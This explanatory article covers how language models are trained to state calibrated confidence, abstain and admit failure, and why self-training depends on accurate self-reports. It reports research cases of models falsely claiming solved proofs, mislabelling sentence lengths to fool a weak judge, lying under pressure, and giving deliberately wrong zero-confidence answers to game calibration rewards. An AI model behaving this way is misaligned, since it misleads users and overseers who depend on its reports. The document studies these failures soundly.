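# Training language models to report uncertainty and admit failure, and why self-training depends on it

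## What it means for a model to report uncertainty or admit failure

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that generates text in reply to a request. Some of that text is about the model itself, such as how likely its answer is to be right, whether it has an answer at all, what it tried and whether the attempt worked. A model's statement about its own knowledge, answer or actions is a *self-report*. Users depend on self-reports when checking the answer is slow or beyond their ability. Models have often given inaccurate self-reports, usually by presenting a bad answer as confidently as a good one, and developers now try to correct this in training.

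Mathematical proofs illustrate the problem well because a proof can look convincing and still contain one false step. In July 2025 OpenAI tried an experimental model on the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), the model worked for two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. It solved five problems and offered no proof for the sixth. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Sheryl Hsu, one of the three researchers behind the model, recalled that the team had used a great deal of computation on the sixth problem and got back "No answer". The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better at knowing* includes a similar story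 from her colleague Noam Brown. A Stanford professor had sent him the same hard problem at every release of a reasoning model, and every earlier model had returned a wrong solution. The new model could not solve it either, but its output acknowledged this.

Both stories come from the people who built the model, and two problems are too few to estimate a rate, but the stories mark a change from a few months earlier. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, with four attempts at each. The best model averaged 30% of the points and most scored below 5%, yet the models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. The notable exception was OpenAI's o3, which said in two of its attempts at problem 2 that it could not find a rigorous solution.

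### Four kinds of self-report

If the model has no valid proof for the olympiad's sixth problem, it could still produce a proof and add, "I put the chance that this is right at 15%." That is a *stated confidence*, a probability attached to an answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two probabilities that are easy to confuse. P(True) is the probability that a particular answer is correct, so it concerns a fact about the world even when the model wrote the answer. P(IK), for "I know", concerns the model, because it is the probability that the model will answer the question correctly, assessed before anyone has seen an answer.

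A model can also write "I don't know" and stop, which is called *abstention*. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, treats abstention as a matter of degree, with partial forms such as a refusal that still suggests a likely answer. The survey also includes refusals of unanswerable questions and harmful requests. For self-reports, the relevant cases are those in which the model declines because it lacks the knowledge or skill to answer.

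A third possible reply is "I tried induction, and step 3 fails." This is an *admission of failure*, a statement made after an attempt that the task is unsolved or unfinished. It can come with useful work. *Discover and Prove* (2026), a paper on a system for automated theorem proving, includes a prompt that forbids the model to cover gaps with a guess. If the model finds no complete solution, it must say so and present only the partial results it can prove. An admission differs from an abstention in that it describes an attempt rather than withholding an answer, though one reply can do both, as OpenAI's "No answer" did after hours of work.

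Finally, the model might give its proof without comment and, when asked afterwards, write, "I guessed the key lemma and never checked it." Researchers at OpenAI train models to produce such reports, which they call *confessions*. A confession is separate from the answer it describes, and training rewards it only for honesty. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, give the example of a letter whose sentences had to alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" or "(18)" whatever their true length, and the labels could fool a weak automatic judge. In its confession, the model reported that it had failed to meet the word counts. Admitting this did not lower its reward for the letter.

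A model can return no proof without reporting anything about itself. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran two versions of a Google DeepMind mathematics agent on ten research-level problems. On four of them, both versions returned no solution, sometimes printing "No solution found" and sometimes running out of time. Running out of time keeps a bad proof from the reader, but it reports nothing. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) contains a grading rubric for models asked to prove a false theorem. The rubric gives full marks both to a model that calls the theorem false and to one that says only that it cannot prove the theorem as written. Only the second reply is a self-report, and a model that had failed to prove a correct theorem could truthfully say the same thing.

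### How models learn, and what sampling is

A model gets most of its knowledge from *pretraining*, when it learns from a huge body of text how passages are likely to continue. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes this as learning the distribution of language. The text contains errors and half-truths, but the paper's mathematical analysis shows that the training objective would lead to errors even if the text had none. The text is also a poor guide to when a model should say "I don't know", because those words appear where some person did not know something, regardless of what the model knows.

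*Reinforcement learning* (RL) comes afterwards. The model attempts a task many times, and a *verifier*, which may be a program, a proof checker or another trained model, judges each attempt. The judgement becomes a number, the *reward*, and training makes attempts with higher rewards more likely. The choice of what to reward has side effects. Petrov and colleagues observe that current methods usually base the reward on a final answer that software can easily extract, so developers instruct models to put it in a box. Many of the models they tested boxed an answer even on problems that asked only for a proof. The reward may also depend on what probability the model states or whether it abstains, and the exact formula then determines which self-reports receive higher rewards.

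Both RL and the study of uncertainty rely on *sampling several attempts*. At each point in a text the model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces, and software draws one at random, so the same question can get different answers. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the question of which dwarf is a chief character in *The Lord of the Rings*. Three of ten sampled answers are right (Gimli) and seven are wrong, so the model's expected accuracy is 0.3. Kadavath and colleagues also use the fraction of sampled answers that are right, as the true value against which they test the model's P(IK). A model's knowledge is therefore often a matter of degree, and judging a plain "I don't know" requires a cut-off. At 0.3, "I don't know" is correct if knowing means being right at least half the time, but incorrect if one time in four is enough.

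### Calibration and the three rates

A model is *calibrated* when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it gives 100 answers at 70% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives 100 at 90% and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0 and 30 percentage points, so the average gap, called the expected calibration error, is 15 points. Kadavath and colleagues calculate it this way, using ten groups of equal size.

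A model can have low calibration error and still be uninformative. If it gets half of all questions right and attaches 50% to every answer, its calibration error is zero, but no one can use those numbers to sort good answers from bad. Poorly calibrated probabilities, on the other hand, can still be informative. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that they know the answer, using only trivia questions. The models could then distinguish to a significant extent between mathematics and code questions they could answer and those they could not, even though their probabilities on these questions were poorly calibrated.

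Abstention calls for different bookkeeping. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, which presents a test of factual questions, sorts every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The shares of the three are the *success rate*, the *error rate* and the *abstention rate*, and they must add up to one. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article with the same title as the paper, gives the rates on that test for two models that are no longer recent:

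| Model | Success | Abstention | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 52% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 1% | 75% |

o4-mini ranks slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini when only correct answers count, but gpt-5-thinking-mini answered far fewer questions. About 46% of its answers were right, compared with about 24% of o4-mini's.

### Honest reports and accurate reports

These definitions are hard to apply in a few cases, and those cases help show what a self-report should provide to a user or a training procedure.

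A perfectly calibrated model can still give many wrong answers if it never abstains. Suppose it answers 100 questions, 40 at 90% confidence and 60 at 10%. It gets 36 of the 40 right and 6 of the 60, so its success rate is 42% and its error rate is 58%. If it instead declines to answer whenever its confidence is below 50%, its success rate falls to 36% and its abstention rate rises to 60%, but its error rate drops to 4%. Its knowledge and calibration are the same in both cases. Calibration provides the information needed to decide when to answer, but the model or the user still has to make that decision, and the user needs to see the confidences to do so.

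A model can also abstain on questions it could answer. Yang and colleagues measure this by comparing a model before and after honesty training. Its *over-conservativeness* is the share it now declines of the questions it used to answer correctly. Its *prudence* is the share it declines of the questions it used to miss and still doesn't get right. The overall honesty score is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness. A model that declines everything scores 0.5, and so does a model that never declines, which seems right, since neither reveals anything about what it knows. The score doesn't distinguish between a model that declined because it underestimated its knowledge and one that had the answer but withheld it because declining was safer. "I don't know" is inaccurate in both cases, but dishonest only in the second.

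Separating honesty from accuracy requires some way to tell what a model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood, provided that it answers consistently when asked again. A lie is a statement that differs from this belief and is meant to be taken as true. Accuracy is whether the belief matches the facts. When prompts gave models a reason to lie, models trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87 across 27 models) but less honest (−0.60). These results show that honesty does not automatically increase with knowledge, but the figures may not hold for self-reports, because the models dated from early 2025 or before and the statements were more about the world than about the models themselves.

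A model's sincere report about itself can be wrong. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) divides honesty into self-knowledge, awareness of what one knows and does not know, and self-expression, conveying it faithfully. A model may have self-expression without self-knowledge. One version of the Google DeepMind agent returned a proof for the seventh research problem that had passed the agent's own verifier. A separate checking step judged the proof fixable and revised it. The mathematicians who reviewed the result found it critically flawed because it applied a rule about Euler characteristics without the finiteness conditions the rule requires. Feng and colleagues report no sign that the system had detected the flaw and hidden it.

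The false claims of success on the USA olympiad were probably mostly of this sort too. Petrov and colleagues also gave models a marking scheme and a correct solution and had them grade the proofs. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points out of 42, while human graders gave them 0.9. Claude 3.7 gave its own proofs 18.4, while the humans gave them 1.5. A model may judge a finished proof differently from one it is still writing, but models that overrate their work this badly even with the solution in front of them could easily have claimed success without lying. Training for honesty alone would not correct this overrating. Barak and colleagues found that models confessed less often to faults that came from confusion than to intentional ones.

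A model can also guess correctly and say that it is guessing. Asked about the dwarf, it might write, "I'm guessing, but Gimli." Both the answer and the report are right, since a correct guess is still a guess. This one success wouldn't refute a stated confidence of 30% either; only the record over many such answers could do that. Such responses do complicate the calculation of rates. Yang and colleagues count a response that contains both an "I don't know" phrase and the right answer among the "I don't know" replies, but credit it as "loosely correct" when they compute accuracy. An evaluation must therefore settle which convention it follows before its three rates can add up. The label matters more in mathematics. Petrov and colleagues saw models check a pattern on small cases and then assert it in general. If the models had added "I have checked this only for small cases", the same text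 would have been an accurate report of incomplete work.

An *honest* self-report matches what the model believes about itself, and an *accurate* one matches the facts about its knowledge, its answer or its actions. Honesty is enough if the concern is deception, but someone who acts on the report needs a *trustworthy* one, which is accurate and stays accurate when training rewards depend on it. This is hard to achieve because a model rewarded for reporting success can earn the reward without succeeding.

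### The question for self-training

*Self-training* means training a model on its own outputs and using the model's own judgement, wholly or partly, to decide which outputs to keep or reward. The model's judgement that an attempt succeeded takes the place of an answer key or a proof checker. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, train a model on its own sampled answers but compare them with known correct ones, so a mistaken self-assessment doesn't affect which answers are selected.

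Without that outside comparison, a sincere mistake can enter the training data as easily as a lie, and the next version of the model learns from it. Hence the claim that self-training can't be trusted until the model's reports about itself can be. Whether the claim holds depends on how accurate those reports can become, whether they stay accurate once training rewards them, and how much an outside verifier, or agreement among many samples, can compensate for their errors.

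## Why ordinary training teaches models to guess

A *hallucination* is a plausible falsehood that a language model states as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a preprint from September 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai and three co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. They argue that pretraining makes some errors of this sort almost unavoidable, and that later training fails to remove them because right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess more than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version in the journal Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, with the same argument and new experiments.

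### Errors from error-free text

A model trained only on true statements can still make false ones. It makes few errors where the text follows a pattern, as spelling and grammar do. But birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from everyone else's.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. An estimator that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample to approximate the probability that the next item will be new. About 20% of further birthday statements would therefore concern people whose birthdays the model never saw. The model has learned that such sentences end in a date, so it supplies one, and that date is almost always wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that the hallucination rate after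 pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because those appear many times.

The birthday result belongs to a more general one, which compares writing valid text with recognising it. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts and half are errors drawn at random. The model's own probabilities sort them: a text passes if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If V is the number of valid texts, then

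error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is how often the model's output is an error. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts that pass and their total in the training distribution. There are two ways to misclassify a text. If an error passes, the model gives it a probability above 1/E and will sometimes write it. If a valid text fails, the model gives it too little probability. When δ is small, the model's total for the failing texts must also be close to their total in the training distribution, so the missing probability goes to errors.

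The formula can be checked on a single unseen birthday. A model with no information gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, set by the 364 wrong dates, so every date is classified as invalid. Only the true date is misclassified, which makes the misclassification rate one half. With two valid replies (the true date and "I don't know") and δ at zero, the lower bound on the error rate is 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

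A model could avoid all such errors by always writing "I don't know", but it would then poorly match text that usually gives a date, and δ would be large. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* therefore claims inevitability only for models fresh from pretraining. A system that looked up a fixed list of answers and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. The preprint treats δ as a measure of calibration, but δ concerns the probabilities a model assigns to texts, not the confidence it states. A model that declines every question about an unseen birthday is miscalibrated in this sense, but its reports about what it knows can still be accurate.

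Rarity doesn't explain every hallucination. Models have often invented references, even though other texts usually mention a published book or article several times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Some errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" across ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

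### What right-or-wrong grading pays for

After pretraining, developers train the model further and compare versions on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing a date correctly, guessing scores 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Over 100 such questions, a model that always guesses gains about five points and loses none for its roughly 95 false answers. Guessing has a higher average score than "I don't know" whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

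If errors are penalized, guessing is worthwhile only when the guess is likely enough to be right. If a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero only when p exceeds L/(1 + L). With a penalty of one point, the threshold is 50%, and the 5% guess scores −0.9 on average. Penalties of three and nine points raise the threshold to 75% and 90%.

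Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards in mid-2025 to see how common right-or-wrong grading is. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". One of these is SWE-bench, a test of software repair, where a wrong fix scores the same as a statement that the model has no fix. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score replies to real user requests out of ten. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with problems such as factual errors, so a hallucination may score higher than "I don't know" there too. Ten is a small sample, but developers cited many of these benchmarks when they released models.

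The SimpleQA comparison between o4-mini and a small GPT-5 model shows the effect on rankings. Kalai and colleagues reran it, first with the plain questions and then with an added instruction telling the model that only correct answers earn credit and that it should make its best guess.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
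| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini trails by 4.6 points on the plain questions but moves ahead when told to guess, so its lower score came from abstaining rather than from less knowledge. Guessing raised its rate of right answers by 5.8 points and its rate of wrong answers by 55.9 points.

Judging models by accuracy can also lead developers to reject methods that reduce errors. Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain when the model judged its two answers inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%, but right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. Accuracy dropped for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have discarded the check. When each wrong answer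 lost a point, all four models scored higher with the check than without it.

Kalai and his co-authors propose that benchmarks keep their questions but state the scoring in the prompt, which they call an *open rubric*. A model can then guess when the scoring rewards guessing and abstain when it penalizes errors heavily. Evaluators can also compare models fairly at several penalty levels, since no model has to infer the penalty.

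### The same payoff in reinforcement learning

Benchmarks affect training indirectly, by influencing which model versions and methods developers keep. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as mathematics problems, applies the same scoring directly during training. Suppose the verifier gives one point for a right answer and zero otherwise, and a model abstains in 80% of its attempts at a hard question and guesses in the other 20%. If 5% of the guesses are right, guesses earn 0.05 on average and abstentions earn nothing, so the average reward over all attempts is 0.01.

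Training therefore makes the model guess more often. If every guess fails, guesses and abstentions all score zero, so training doesn't favour abstention either. The developer has to reward abstention or penalise errors to make abstaining the better choice. The plain reward is also the same whether or not an agent admits that it left a task unfinished.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how current training affects abstention. The test contains over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions have no known answer; others rest on a false premise, depend on opinion or concern events after the model's training. Others leave the user's intention unclear or omit a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight in a question that gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give. The researchers made mathematics problems unanswerable by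 deleting everything before the final question. A language model judged whether each reply abstained, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. The main measure is *recall*, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained.

Larger models did hardly better than smaller ones. Among Meta's Llama models, going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on average recall. Training for reasoning made results worse. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models from which they were made. Abstention fell even on mathematics and science, the subjects such training emphasises. When a problem lacked a detail, the models often invented it and solved the resulting problem. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems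 and fell on another.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since DeepSeek's distilled model learned from a larger model's outputs. Tülu 3 is a series of open models whose developers released a version after each stage of training, so the stages can be compared. Learning from example replies and then from preferences mostly raised recall, except on questions whose context lacked a needed detail. The last stage, reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions that a program could check, lowered recall. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the clear-cut reward for correctness caused the drop, which fits the payoff above, but they did not train a version with a different reward.

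Other results suggest that reasoning training need not have this effect. Unanswerable questions differ from questions whose answers a model doesn't know. On SimpleQA, where every question has an answer, OpenAI found that its early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini declined to answer more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI suggested that the reasoning models may use their reasoning to recognise what they don't know. The contrast between GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, both reasoning models, also suggests that much depends on the rest of the training.

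The main AbstentionBench results cover models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The SimpleQA runs by Kalai and colleagues, from February 2026, test a different skill but show that newer models still guess. Without the consistency check, the four models in those runs gave wrong answers to between about 28% and 47% of the questions.

Human preferences may also encourage guessing. Developers commonly train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of replies, and then train the language model to score well with it. If people choose the more confident reply when they can't check either one, this training rewards confidence whether or not the answer is right. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that a bias towards definitive answers explains why longer reasoning hurt abstention. But the evidence on preference training is mixed. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*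 cites work in which it reduced hallucinations, and Tülu's preference stage mostly improved abstention.

### Objections and replies

Changing how benchmarks are scored may not change how developers train models. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it trailed o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, so a developer can already accept a lower score in exchange for fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues reply that scores guide the choice of data, architectures and algorithms throughout development, and that adding one more hallucination test has little effect when many benchmarks reward guessing. Their experiment supports part of this, since it shows that a developer who judged by accuracy would reject a useful check. It doesn't show that any developer would train differently under new scoring.

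Stating the penalty also doesn't make a model account for it. When the prompt announced the equivalent of a three-point or nine-point penalty, all four newer models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had declined every question. Open rubrics can expose this overconfidence, but removing it requires training.

Users may also dislike a model that often declines to answer, as GPT-5-mini did on 63% of the plain questions. How much this matters depends on how much an error harms them. Suppose a right answer is worth one point to a user and "I don't know" is worth zero. On the figures in the table, GPT-5-mini is better for that user than o4-mini if a wrong answer loses more than about 0.08 points. If "I don't know" annoys the user as much as a wrong answer, o4-mini is better whatever the penalty.

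Kalai and colleagues accept that the right balance between guessing and abstaining varies, since an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator. An open rubric handles this when someone states the stakes, but they concede that users rarely do. They also acknowledge that sorting replies into correct, incorrect and abstaining leaves out a reply such as "I would guess...", which might satisfy a user who wants an answer with a warning.

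A more important objection for self-reports is that the theory doesn't show that a model can tell which of its answers are errors. It gives only a lower limit on errors and the confidence below which abstaining scores better than answering. OpenAI argues in its web article on the preprint that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. A model that declined every question would also avoid hallucinating, but to abstain usefully, a model needs some sign of which questions it can't answer. For an unseen birthday, it only has to detect that it doesn't know the date (P(IK)), which is less demanding than judging whether a particular date is correct (P(True)).

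The SimpleQA results suggest that models have such signs. GPT-5-mini was right on about 43% of the plain questions it chose to answer. When told to guess, it answered nearly all of them, but only about 9% of the extra answers were right. This estimate is rough because it compares separate runs, but it implies that GPT-5-mini mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. The consistency check was also selective, but less so. For every 100 questions, it removed about 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones from Gemini 3 Pro's output and left 9 wrong ones.

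Models sometimes give a definite answer even when their internal representations or written reasoning show signs of a problem. Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found that reasoning models represent internally whether a mathematics problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. Kirichenko and colleagues found cases where models expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning but omitted it from their final answers.

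## Training a model to state how likely it is to be right

A penalty for wrong answers can teach a model when to answer, but a user who gets an answer still can't tell whether the model was 55% or 95% sure of it. A model can learn to state how sure it is if its training reward depends on the number it gives. The reward has to be highest when that number is honest, because otherwise training would teach the model to overstate or understate its confidence.

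### A reward that favours honest probabilities

A *proper scoring rule* is a formula for grading stated probabilities that gives the best average score for stating the true probability. Some reasonable-looking formulas don't do this. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the penalty is the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average penalty is 0.42 for stating 0.3 but only 0.3 for stating 0, so understating confidence gets a better score. Squaring the gap fixes this. The average penalty for stating 0.3 falls to 0.21, while the penalty for stating 0 stays at 0.3. The squared gap is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 as a way to check weather forecasts.

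Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine the Brier score with the usual reward for a right answer. They call the method RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, writes an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

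where "correct" is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (p − q)²

The term (p − q)² penalizes misstated confidence and is zero only when q equals p. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

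If a model's probability of being right is p = 0.3 and it states 0.3, its reward is 0.51 when it is right and −0.09 when it is wrong, which averages 0.09, or 0.3 squared. If it states 0.9, the reward is 0.99 or −0.81, and the average is −0.27 because the model is usually wrong. If it states 0, the reward is 0 either way, so understating its confidence also lowers its average reward.

This reward is closely related to the penalties of an open rubric. Suppose a model must state its confidence before it learns the penalty, and its answer counts only if that confidence is above the threshold that the penalty sets. If the model overstates its confidence, some answers count that lose points on average, and if it understates its confidence, some answers that would gain points are excluded. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning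 for Confidence Calibration* that averaging this score over many thresholds always gives a reward under which no other report earns more on average than an honest one. RLCR's reward is the case in which a threshold t has probability density 2(1 − t), so low thresholds are more common than high ones.

In the formula, p is the chance that the verifier will accept the answer. If the verifier often accepts wrong answers, the confidence that earns the highest reward is too high. Damani and colleagues found that verifier errors could make training on mathematics unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers, which software can check almost perfectly.

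### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, on 20,000 questions from the HotpotQA dataset. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, which are mixed in with irrelevant ones. The researchers deleted one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to guess. They then tested it on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs in place and on six other datasets, which cover trivia, common sense, science and mathematics. In another run, they trained the model on 15,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three mathematics datasets and five others. The table compares RLCR with the base model before this training and with reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. Calibration error is in percentage points.

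| Training | Accuracy in domain | Error in domain | Accuracy outside | Error outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |
| Mathematics: none | 56.1% | 39 | 47.8% | 45 |
| Mathematics: correctness only | 72.9% | 26 | 52.5% | 49 |
| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 10 | 50.9% | 25 |

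In the training domain, RLCR greatly reduced calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. On other subjects, RLCR roughly halved the base model's calibration error, while training on correctness alone increased it. The remaining average error of 21 or 25 points is still large, and a user who took "80%" literally on a subject outside the training domain could be badly misled.

The correctness-only model had not been trained to state its confidence. When the researchers added a phrase asking for it, the model nearly always gave more than 90%. To test whether training in analysing uncertainty explained the difference, they also prompted this model to write an analysis first. Its error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 to 34 points. The RLCR model had an error of 9 points without its analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

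On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, the correctness-only model had a calibration error of 9 points, lower than RLCR's 30. It got 91% of the questions right and always stated a confidence between 85% and 100%, but these confidences didn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The correctness-only model scored 50%, no better than chance, and RLCR scored 73%. Averaged over all six outside datasets, the scores were 50% and 68%.

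Results were similar for two other small models, though the size of the gain varied. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had a calibration error of 9 points after RLCR, compared with 38 after correctness-only training. For the newer Qwen3-8B, the figures were 23 and 36.

### Training only the confidence

In *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers a trivia question and states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Training treats the answer as fixed and rewards only the confidence. If q is that confidence expressed as a probability, the reward is log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. This rule is also proper, but it penalizes false certainty far more than the Brier score does. The penalty for a wrong answer at 99% confidence is about 4.6, compared with 0.98 under the Brier score. At 100% the penalty would be infinite, so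 the researchers cap it.

On TriviaQA, the dataset used for training, calibration error fell from 35 points to 2 and AUROC rose from 59% to 86%, while accuracy stayed at 63%. Without any training, judging confidence by how often several sampled answers agreed gave a calibration error of 11 points and an AUROC of 82%. That is a strong result for a simple method, but the model has to answer each question many times.

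The training transferred unevenly. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, calibration error fell from 45 points to 11. On CommonsenseQA it rose slightly, from 28 to 29, although AUROC improved from 54% to 64%.

Damani and colleagues tested a similar approach with the Brier score. They took the model already trained for correctness and trained it further on its analysis and confidence alone. Its calibration error was 8 points on HotpotQA and 25 on other datasets, compared with 3 and 21 for RLCR. Learning to answer and to judge the answer at the same time may therefore improve calibration somewhat. But separate training can't reward the model for giving worse answers.

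### Rewards that favour wrong answers

A calibration reward can favour worse answers because a model can easily be calibrated about an answer that is sure to be wrong. Under the Brier score alone, such an answer gets no penalty if the model states a confidence of 0, while an answer with an honest confidence of 50% gets a penalty of 0.25. When Damani and colleagues trained whole responses on the Brier score alone, the model soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so it was perfectly calibrated but had zero accuracy.

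RLCR avoids this by giving an extra point for a right answer, but that point has to be large enough relative to the penalty. Suppose a developer doubles the Brier penalty. A model that gives its best answer and honestly reports its chance p of being right then earns 2p² − p on average, which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. On every question it would probably get wrong, the model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. At p = 0.3, for example, an honest answer earns −0.12 on average.

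Tan and colleagues looked for this behaviour in three small models. The table gives the accuracy of one of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on mathematics problems from DeepMath and on HotpotQA questions from which the researchers had removed two paragraphs at random.

| Reward | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53% | 42% | 63% | 21% |
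| RLCR | 51% | 40% | 63% | 20% |
| RLCR, double penalty | 0% | 0% | 53% | 10% |
| Correctness plus log score | 0% | 0% | 20% | 2% |

With the double penalty, the model stopped solving DeepMath problems altogether. On HotpotQA it lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and half on hard ones, which fits the prediction that it would give up where its chances were low. The log score did more damage, as expected, because it makes giving up the better choice whenever the chance of success is below about 65%, compared with 50% under the double penalty. Some models ended up replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. That reply is perfectly calibrated, but it understates what the model could do, since the same model trained with a different reward solved about half of the easy problems.

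These failures don't always appear. On BigMath, another set of mathematics problems, the double penalty left accuracy almost unchanged. Damani and colleagues also trained a model with correctness plus the log score, and it reached 59.5% on HotpotQA, only slightly below RLCR. But in a toy task, where the model guessed the next of five options from a few earlier draws, the same reward led it to give an invalid answer almost every time. A developer can't rule out the problem by testing on one dataset, and a rise in overall accuracy could hide a loss on the hardest questions.

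A sound reward doesn't guarantee good training either. Tan and colleagues tested a mixture of the Brier and log scores that gives a model no incentive to answer wrongly. The 3B model trained with this mixture solved only 33% of the easy DeepMath problems, compared with 51% when trained with RLCR.

They also compared rewards that penalize overstated and understated confidence differently. RLCR penalizes overstating confidence by 20 points as much as understating it by 20. Other rewards penalize one of these errors less, although the honest number still gets the highest reward. Models trained with them generally leaned towards the error that was penalized less, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many replies had an invalid format. All these rewards would have led to the same honest number if training had found the best policy, so in practice the shape of the penalty matters as well as its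 optimum.

### Does calibration survive other training?

Developers rarely train a model on calibration alone. They also train it to please users, which can encourage *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. A model that learns to agree confidently with falsehoods might also become worse at estimating how likely its own answers are to be right.

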